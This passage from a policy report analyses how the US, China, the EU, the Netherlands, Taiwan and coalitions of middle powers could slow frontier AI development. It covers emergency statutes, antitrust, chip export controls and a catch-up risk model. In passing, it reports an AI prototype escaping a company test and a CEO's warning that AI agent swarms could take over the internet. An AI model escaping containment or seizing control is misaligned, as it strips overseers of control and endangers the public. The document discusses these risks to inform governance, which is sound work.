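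That objection is strongest against an order to leave chips idle. An order that reserved 70% of compute for customers, or for defending hospitals and banks against hackers, would look more like an ordinary allocation because it would redirect capacity rather than cut it. The government would still have to convince a judge that slower AI research promotes the national defense, even though its own policy has been that American leadership in AI promotes it.

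President Biden set a partial precedent in 2023, when he used the Defense Production Act's separate information-gathering power to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A reporting requirement is far easier to defend than a limit on training, and a president could use the reports to identify which companies a limit would affect.

### Emergency economic powers

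The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, is the basis for many American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that originates mostly outside the United States. The president may then regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Such orders can take effect immediately.

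The first obstacle to using IEEPA against an American training run is that the law requires a foreign element. People who want to slow AI worry mostly about American models in American data centres. Government lawyers could point to a developer's foreign shareholders or to the risk that a hostile state would steal the model, but they would then have to persuade a judge that the training run involved foreign property in the law's sense.

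The second obstacle is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country, and in February the court ruled 6–3 that the law does not authorize tariffs. The six justices agreed that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. That reasoning would not defeat an order against a training run, because such an order would raise no revenue. The court also gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what IEEPA allows.

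Chief Justice John Roberts went further and applied the major questions doctrine, which requires a president who claims a power of vast economic and political significance to point to clear permission from Congress. The court had used this kind of reasoning to reject the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate for 84 million workers. Roberts saw no exception for emergency laws, and he counted it against Trump that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. A company could make the same argument against an order to slow AI, especially because so much of the stock market is tied to the technology.

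But only two other justices, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. Three more reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way, and the other three dissented. Roberts also rejected an exception for foreign affairs mainly because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone, which is not obviously true of a power to restrict AI. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

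### Could Washington order a slowdown today?

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could make American companies pace frontier development "with essentially no further preparation". It concedes that some of its proposals, such as an agency that can compel audits, may need Congress to act.

The reader who criticized the use of the Defense Production Act replied, "There is no law that lets anyone do this." The reader argued that agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, and that a new rule under an existing law usually takes 12 to 24 months of drafting and public comment. Companies could then sue, and a single judge could suspend the rule. A new statute would take even longer. Even after the financial collapse of September 2008, Congress took about 22 months to pass the Dodd–Frank Act. The reader expected an enforceable limit to take four to six years, including the time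 to set up an agency and write its rules.

If work on the rules began in August 2026, they would arrive between 2030 and 2032. Members of the AI Futures Project have median estimates between 2027 and 2030 for when AI fully automates coding. If these estimates are right, the rules would probably arrive after the development they were meant to slow.

No statute clearly covers a pause, but the part of the tariff ruling that relied on the major questions doctrine was not the view of the whole court. A pause might not have to wait for formal rulemaking, since the June letter to Anthropic took effect within hours. Congress can also act quickly, as it did when it passed emergency laws within days after the September 11 attacks and early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

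The tariffs also show how long an unlawful order can last. Trump announced the first of them in February 2025. Three lower courts ruled against the government that year, but the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court's decision, a year after the announcement. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review. A president who ordered a pause might likewise get months of compliance before losing in court. Those months would be a large part of the year or so that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain by acting alone.

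No president could count on that, because a judge might instead suspend the order within days and keep it suspended during the appeal. The same reader also raised a serious objection to issuing an order that the president expects the courts to strike down, arguing that plans which depend on evading the constitution make the AI safety movement look childish. A short pause that companies are willing to accept is therefore the most that a president could safely plan on without Congress. The president would want a statute for a longer pause, or for any pause that a company is determined to resist.

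### A new law from Congress

Congress could authorize the president to impose any of the limits in the previous section by naming them in a statute. The statute could cap research compute, require a waiting period for new models and give auditors a legal right to enter companies' premises. Clear wording would remove the major questions problem, although companies could still bring constitutional challenges.

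The best-known proposal from a developer, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would not go that far. Amodei compares frontier models to airliners and recommends a law modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's powers. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model it found unsafe. He also wants safeguards against political favoritism and thinks stricter rules may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

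Like the June order, this proposal concentrates on release. To slow development itself, the law would also have to cover internal use.

The bill would be hard to pass because several committees in each chamber would have a claim on it and most contested legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. In June, members of both parties released a discussion draft of a federal AI framework, but it would temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Supporters of a slowdown might have to give up existing state rules to get a federal law that was no stricter than those rules.

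One reader doubted the president's powers and another partly disagreed, but both thought supporters should write a bill now. Enron's collapse led to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in about eight months, and the next serious AI incident could give a finished draft similar momentum.

### What states can do

States have acted sooner than Congress. Amodei, whose company supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, describes all three as transparency laws. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report critical incidents, but do not require them to slow down. SB 53 also requires regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally, so it covers some systems that a rule about releases would not.

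A state could try to go further, and the AI Futures Project considers it plausible that state enforcement would be enough for some of its pacing options. But a developer could respond by training its models in another state, or by arguing in court that the law burdened interstate commerce too heavily. States have firmer control over the land, water and electricity that data centres need, and could use that control to limit the growth of compute within their borders.

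Trump has tried to discourage state regulation. In December 2025 he signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order meant to create a single, light national standard. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws in court and attach conditions to federal funding. It does not cancel any state law by itself, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). The Justice Department set up a task force for the lawsuits in January, and later joined a case that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

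The order also calls for legislation that would override many state AI laws. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the few exceptions include laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general reforms to permitting. If Congress followed that plan, states might lose the power to regulate models but keep much of their control over the data centers where companies train them.

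### Voluntary restraint and outside evaluators

Companies can slow down without any of these laws. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for an immediate slowdown and warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

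The companies' most concrete promise was to give independent evaluators access. Anthropic committed to "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with that access could notice a dangerous training run long before the model's release, but the pledge gives them no power to stop it.

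A company can also withdraw a voluntary invitation. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's post observed that developers who took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could redact findings and leave. Banks can't, because their examiners have a legal right to inspect them. If a president wanted evaluators to stay after recommending a halt, a statute like the one for banks would be the surest way.

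AI companies have shown limited restraint. OpenAI briefly stopped training after the July breach, and in August it said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Both decisions applied only to OpenAI's own models, and the company could reverse them at any time.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for anything in return. He wants product liability, rather than government approval, to keep AI companies in check (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). No law requires a developer to train at full speed, but the competitive pressure described earlier remains, which is why Amodei wants the leading developers to coordinate.

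Liability could make risky development more expensive without a licensing agency, but it depends on somebody suing. Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff after the July attack, but a reader of the AI Futures Project's post said it had since agreed to a takeover by Nvidia and thought a lawsuit now looked unlikely. Courts also award damages after the harm is done, which is little use against an irreversible catastrophe.

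### The antitrust problem

AI companies that coordinate a slowdown risk violating the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that the slowdown might have harmed people who paid for subscriptions.

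*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' own public statements. They cite Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. To win, they have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that each called for a slowdown. Amodei's remark could help either side, since it suggests both that Anthropic knew the legal danger and that it had not yet agreed to anything.

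A president can reduce the antitrust risk of safety agreements between AI companies. The Justice Department could announce that it does not intend to sue over a particular agreement, but consumers and state governments could still sue. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers more protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and it gives companies that follow the approved terms a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement that restricts competition less would achieve the purpose. Congress could also pass a specific antitrust exemption for safety agreements.

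A broad exemption could let the largest developers fix prices or shut out smaller rivals in the name of safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks instead. Concerns about competition are easier to answer when the agreement is narrower. Companies could share information about dangerous incidents, for example, without discussing prices or release dates. An agreed limit on research is much harder to separate from competition, because these companies compete to sell better models.

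A president who opposed a slowdown could use the same antitrust law to hinder it. An investigation might be enough to make companies stop talking to each other, even if the government never went to court.

### The Trump administration's position

Trump gave little support to the September calls for a slowdown. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. According to ABC News, the White House supported the race between developers and did not want the United States to lose its edge over China.

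In the June White House order, Trump had likewise refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". That position allows for voluntary testing and for emergency action against a particular model, such as the export-control letter to Anthropic, but it is hard to reconcile with a general limit on development.

### Political limits

Even a willing president would face heavy resistance from investors. In September Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing share offerings that could break records, although OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. A long pause would make both companies harder to value and could hurt many savers who own technology shares. Some investors also distrust the companies' motives. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's plan would concentrate power at Anthropic.

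Lobbying can weaken even a voluntary policy. An earlier draft of the June order would have given the government more time to examine new models before release. The Washington Times reported that companies worried about product delays and that accounts of the opposition named Musk, Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI reportedly supported the order. The final version allowed no more than 30 days for this review and left participation up to the companies.

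Elections limit how long a policy can last. Trump's term ends in January 2029, in the middle of the period when the AI Futures Project's members expect AI to automate coding. A successor could withdraw an executive order on the first day in office, much as Trump did with Biden's reporting rule. The Biden administration issued its last major AI export rule in January 2025, and by May the Commerce Department had announced that it would rescind the rule.

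Companies can plan around such reversals. If they expect the next president to lift a limit, they have good reason to keep buying chips and preparing experiments while the limit is in force. They would have less reason to expect a statute to be lifted quickly, since repealing it would take another vote in Congress.

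## What other national leaders can do

Most heads of government have no frontier developer in their country that they could order to slow down. China's leaders have strong developers at home, the European Union can set conditions for selling models to its 450 million people, and the Netherlands and Taiwan make equipment and chips that frontier developers everywhere need. A leader with none of these can do little alone except try to influence the countries that have them.

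### China

China's leaders could stop their own companies more easily than a US president could. The Communist Party has branches inside large private companies, and Chinese courts do not overrule the party's leadership. In November 2020 regulators halted a record share offering by the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. From July 2021 to April 2022 the authorities approved no new video games, so studios could not sell games they had finished.

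China's government could treat AI models the same way. Since August 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the Chinese public generative AI that could sway public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, could keep new models off the market by refusing to register them. But the rules exempt models not offered to the public, so limiting internal use would take a separate order.

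The government also has leverage over data centres, which need official approval for land and electricity and often depend on state money. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres less than 30% complete to remove any foreign AI chips. The government could probably use the same power to cap the number of chips that data centres install.

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would have to register before exporting them, and models trained on what the government calls "core data" could not leave the country, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Foreigners could still use the models through apps and websites because the controls would cover only transfers of the underlying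 technology, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The controls would not slow development inside China, but they could slow the spread of Chinese models that developers elsewhere download and build on.

So far Chinese regulators have used their powers mainly to police content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's tougher enforcement to rules on labelling AI-generated material and to new rules for particular sectors. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the Cyberspace Administration extended its AI safety framework to agents and open-source models in September.

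Beijing is reluctant to pause mainly because it fears falling further behind. The most capable models are American, so a pause in China alone would not stop the frontier from advancing. China is also short of chips. New US rules took effect on 19 November, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began halting some Chinese orders for advanced chips unless the customer had an American licence. Chinese designers will mostly have to use older manufacturing processes, without the fast memory and advanced packaging that powerful AI chips need, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Beijing might welcome an agreement that also restrained the better-supplied United States, but it has little reason to pause on its own.

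China's local governments could be another obstacle, because they compete for AI companies and data centres. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. If Beijing capped compute, some local officials might protect data centres that bring in investment and tax revenue.

Xi's 2026 speeches give little sign that he is considering a slowdown. On 17 July he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must remain "always under human control" and called for early-warning and emergency response systems. In the same speech, he urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" and described AI as a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026).

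By November Xi was talking mostly about growth. He presented China to business executives as a "super-sized innovation testing ground" for frontier technologies (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). A day later, he asked the region's leaders to "encourage the broad application of AI" (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026).

Chinese officials are more open to talking. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Guo did not offer to limit development, but Xi's statements about human control could help Chinese officials justify a limit after a serious accident.

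### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same threshold Anthropic now recommends for large developers. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model for dangers, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

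The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model in the EU, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

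These powers apply to an American company because it sells in Europe. They have much less effect on what it trains in Texas, because the act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. The prototype that escaped from OpenAI's test in July would probably have fallen outside the rules. A company can also keep a model out of Europe and release it elsewhere. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold an upcoming model from the EU because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable.

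The Commission has more influence when a company would rather change its model everywhere than build a separate European version. People call this the Brussels effect. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht accepts that separate products are impractical, so rules for the European market can amount to rules for development. But Leicht doubts that the Commission could enforce a rule that seriously burdened a frontier developer, because the company would ask the US government to intervene. Leicht considers the act's code of practice on safety effective, but is unsure how much it adds to California's SB 53.

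That objection is about political will, which a disaster might change. But even a determined Commission could only make American training less profitable, not order it to halt.

### The Netherlands and the machines that make chips

The Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on the most advanced chips. It makes about 70 a year, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. The EU cannot force its members to restrict exports of this equipment, but each member can impose controls for reasons of public security. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, the Dutch government used that power in 2023 to restrict exports of some of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type.

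The 2023 controls also showed how a delay between announcing controls and enforcing them can backfire. The Netherlands and Japan announced their plans in March, but Japan did not start enforcing its controls until July, and the Netherlands until September. Chinese companies used the time to stockpile equipment. China's imports of chipmaking equipment in June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023, and most of the machines came from those two countries.

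A Dutch government could act faster on machines that already require an export licence. It could start refusing applications without publishing the change, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*.

Even an immediate embargo on chipmaking machines would slow AI only gradually, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they had. Suppose developers own 100 units of compute and their stock normally doubles every six months, the rate Gan assumes. They would have 400 units after one year and 1,600 after two. If an embargo held factories' output at 100 units every six months, developers would still have 300 units after one year and 500 after two. A complete halt to chip deliveries would hold the stock at 100 from the start.

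ASML could have a faster effect by refusing to service its machines. Its engineers work on site with customers' equipment, and Dylan notes that they can learn some repairs only through experience. Without these engineers, factories would probably lose output as machines broke down.

The Netherlands would struggle to use its control over ASML's exports against the United States. Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the negotiations over sales to China between 2022 and 2024, and none of the Americans cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back from tougher measures. ASML builds its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and their light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. American export rules can also cover foreign products made with US technology. The United States could respond to an embargo by cutting off parts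 or putting pressure on Dutch finance or security.

Dylan concludes that a country that controls a bottleneck has real leverage over a stronger country only if the stronger country can't easily find a substitute, the stronger country would lose more from a cut-off, and the weaker country could survive retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands meets the first condition because of ASML, but probably fails the third.

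The Dutch government is struggling to keep control even of ASML's sales to China. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the US would apply its own controls to their equipment, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that the bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk.

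Responding to a US bill to curb ASML's sales, Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites a Reuters report that, if the bill passes, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and may consider countermeasures with the EU.

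Restricting sales to China also has drawbacks. ASML expects about 20% of its sales this year to come from China. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. In 2022 China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that his country "won't just swallow" Dutch alignment with American controls.

### Taiwan and the supply of chips

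A Taiwanese embargo would hurt American developers much sooner than a Dutch one, because TSMC manufactures the chips that Nvidia and other American companies design. New deliveries could start to dwindle within weeks or months, although the chips already in data centres would keep running.

But Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons and for help if China attacks. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the chip production network behind TSMC also deters China, which relies on supply chains it cannot control. A long embargo would weaken that deterrent by pushing other countries to build factories elsewhere, and Taiwan could lose its most important protector.

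Taiwan would be far more likely to help the United States enforce a slowdown than to impose one on it. In June it still did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime (Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China*, 2026), but it now plans to align its rules with American export controls under a trade agreement (Chuang, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, 2026). Its leaders have been uneasy about restricting an industry that has given the island the world's fifth-largest stock market (The Business Times, *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China*, 2026).

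### Coalitions of middle powers

In discussions of AI, "middle powers" usually means advanced economies other than the United States and China. These countries might have more influence if they acted together. In 2025 two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, proposed a binding agreement under which middle powers would try to prevent superintelligence without waiting for either superpower to join.

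Members would restrict exports of AI hardware to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of AI services from them. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, the whole coalition would respond with sanctions, then embargoes and finally economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to self-defence. The organisations hope the superpowers would eventually join, partly because each could put heavy pressure on the other by joining first.

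The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU and Japan together produce slightly more than a fifth of the world's GDP but have only about 7% of its people. The coalition would therefore need India or several other large developing countries, many of which want more access to AI.

A coalition could make a bottleneck much harder to avoid. ASML's machines need German mirrors and lasers, for example, so a joint embargo by the Netherlands and Germany would be harder to get around than a Dutch one. Members could also share the losses from retaliation. But every member would be tempted to leave and sell to the embargoed countries.

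Leicht calls the plan admirably honest about what it would take to stop the superpowers, but "an outright impossible sell". He objects that it offers members no way to back out gradually, rewards those that defect, and would require threats of sabotage against a former ally. He also thinks such campaigns look like attempts to regulate American companies from abroad, which makes Americans more hostile to AI safety. He concedes that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage. He thinks using it would be "economically suicidal", but that they might do so if advanced AI threatened them badly enough.

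Timing is another weakness, as noted in the plan. Economic pressure might work early on, but a superpower that believed superintelligence was close might accept years of isolation to build it first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, instead starts with the United States and China and gives other countries with leverage a possible role later.

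Other proposals for middle powers are not aimed at slowing AI. Leicht recommends that they prepare for misuse and economic disruption, while Forethought, a research organisation, suggests securing access to frontier models and building up industries that advanced AI will need, such as robotics and semiconductors. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) favours small partnerships that combine countries' different strengths. These plans require less of each government, and stronger middle powers might have more influence over a later agreement.

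| Country or bloc | Strongest tool | Likely speed of effect | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Direct orders to companies and data centres | Days to weeks at home | Fear of falling further behind the United States |
| European Union | Restricting or withdrawing models from its market | Months to evaluate a model; little direct effect on training abroad | Developers can leave the market or seek US help |
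| Netherlands | Refusing to export or service ASML machines | A year or more for new machines; sooner for servicing | Dependence on US technology and security |
| Taiwan | Withholding advanced chips | Weeks to months | Dependence on US protection against China |

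## How long one country can slow down alone

A country that slows down alone has only until its competitors catch up. For the United States, that is probably between four months and a year. The length depends partly on how far behind China is today, and even more on how much of China's progress comes from American work, because that contribution would end once American companies stopped.

### How far behind China is

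The AI Futures Project estimates that the best Chinese models are now as capable as the best American models were about 4 to 8 months ago. Outsiders cannot measure this lead directly, because companies in both countries may have stronger models than they have released.

Most public estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. This is a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so a gap between open and closed models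 can also exist within one country.

The gap also depends on the skill. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on similar skills and found that they matched closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

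Epoch AI found that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index since January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, although one strong closed release could reopen the gap.

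Some of these figures probably understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, so the private results are probably a better guide to ability. Unreleased models may add to the American lead. In September Axios reported that OpenAI had used an unreleased model, more powerful than its newest product, to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

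Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable range for planning. Before relying on the upper end, a president would want classified estimates of what Chinese companies have built but not released.

### How American progress reaches China

Chinese developers make some of their progress through their own research and the rest through diffusion, which means gaining from the leader's work. They can read American publications, steal models or algorithms, or use distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model gains some of the stronger one's abilities without its developer having to repeat the research that produced them. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

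On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason China had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

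If the American official is right, a halt in the United States would soon slow China too. The AI Futures Project counts this as a benefit of slowing down alone, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal. But the simplest kind of halt would leave existing models available to customers, so Chinese companies could keep distilling them until there was little left to learn.

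Access to foreign chips also helps China keep up. In a policy paper covered by The Decoder, Anthropic says China has kept up partly through chip smuggling, the use of American compute in foreign data centres, and distillation. According to an analysis cited in the paper, Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will have only 4% of Nvidia's total compute capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is right, tighter controls on smuggling and renting could greatly slow China's own research.

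Nobody has published a good measure of how much China depends on American models. mtslive suggests estimating what share of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. If that share were high, the United States might achieve nearly as much alone as through a global agreement, and much sooner. American companies could also delay public releases while continuing some work internally, which would protect their lead but do less to slow the frontier. mtslive admits all this is speculation.

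### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch a United States that had halted, even though it is only 4 to 8 months behind. Gan's model explains how both figures could be true. It gives the follower's speed as:

speed = a × e^(γt) × p(B) + δ × (L − B)

L is the leader's capability and B is the follower's. On Gan's scale, 0 means AI that fully automates coding and 1 means AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

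The first half of the equation describes the follower's own research. The term a sets its starting speed. The term e^(γt) represents growth in research capacity, which doubles every year in Gan's example. The term p(B) represents how much researchers' own models help them, and it makes research ten times as productive when B is 1 as when B is 0.

The second half is diffusion, or what the follower gains by learning from the leader. L − B is the remaining gap, and δ is the share of it that the follower closes this way each month, which Gan sets at 10.6%. The follower has less to copy as it catches up.

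If the gap is 100 points when the leader stops, Gan's parameters give roughly this path:

| Months after the leader stops | Gap left | Points closed per month by diffusion | Points closed per month by own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 66 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 39 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 18 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

At the start, diffusion supplies 10.6 of the 13 points the follower gains each month, or about 81%. The follower catches the leader in 12 months. It would take less than eight at its initial speed, but its gains from diffusion shrink faster than the gains from its own research grow.

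Gan took the one-year estimate from the AI Futures Project, assumed a lag of six months, and calculated how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent, so the model does not independently confirm the estimate. In a simpler version of the model, diffusion would have to supply 94% of China's progress with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead, but nobody has measured the real share.

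A follower that depended less on diffusion from the leader would catch up sooner. If diffusion supplied 41% of its initial progress instead of 81%, and it started at the same speed, it would need 7.6 months. With no diffusion, it would need six. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even if it learned nothing from the leader, because it would be repeating six months of the leader's progress with more compute than the leader had at the time.

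China has less compute than the United States, but Gan's main example may set the output of Chinese researchers too low. In that example, they accomplish only what the leader could with 1.7% of its compute. If Chinese companies can do much more than that with the chips they own, smuggle or rent, the United States has less than a year. A president who expected to have 12 months might order a six-month pause and lose the lead before the pause ended.

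### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows down can stay ahead for longer than one that stops. In Gan's model, the leader never loses its lead if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through the follower's own research. To do this, the leader needs to use only about 0.86% of its compute for research. If it used 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

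Even a moderate slowdown shrinks the leading country's lead, leaving it fewer months in which it could stop completely without being caught. With 5% of compute for research and 25% for safety, close to the AI Futures Project's proposed shares, the United States would stay ahead throughout. But the time China would need to catch up if the United States halted would fall from 12 months to 4.5 at its lowest point.

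A government can gain time by making its companies harder to copy. Gan calculates that halving diffusion would extend the 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, perhaps through tighter chip controls, would extend them to 13.5. Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost or whether a government could achieve it.

### Rules that help at home and hurt abroad

A rule can make American AI safer and still make the world more dangerous. Gan tested several of the limits described earlier, assuming that China kept racing and did half as well at safety. On the leader's own models, a monthly risk ceiling cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and a waiting period before researchers could use new models cut it to 68%. But both raised the chance that either country would cause a catastrophe:

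| US policy while China races | Global risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Waiting period for new models | 87% | 97% |
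| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The risk ceiling and the waiting period do worst because they slow the leader mainly at the end, whereas fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole period. At full speed, the leader in Gan's model takes 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only three to cover the second, where most of the danger lies. A late slowdown keeps the leader in the second half for longer, while China, which has done less safety work, catches up. Under the risk ceiling, China's share of the global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

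The AI Futures Project instead prefers to slow down late, when a mistake would be most dangerous and more capable AI systems could help with safety research. That makes sense if China is also slowing down or if the United States has a long lead. But Gan's result is a serious objection if the lead is short and China is racing.

Gan's results also favor using a pause for safety research. A one-year pause with all compute serving customers, the easiest kind to enforce, leaves a 71% risk. Moving the research compute to safety instead cuts that to 29%. The AI Futures Project would also like a pause to include safety research, even though that research is hard to audit.

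Most of these benefits depend on the optimistic assumption, used in the table's middle column, that the danger ends when one country reaches the top of the scale, perhaps because it uses its AI to protect everyone. If both countries carry on, even the best pause leaves a 94% risk. The risk then depends heavily on China's safety work. Under one fixed-share rule, it falls from 90% to 51% if China makes safety progress as fast as the United States does at full speed. It falls to 35% if China keeps its slower program but adopts half of what American researchers learn, which gives American companies a good reason to publish their safety research.

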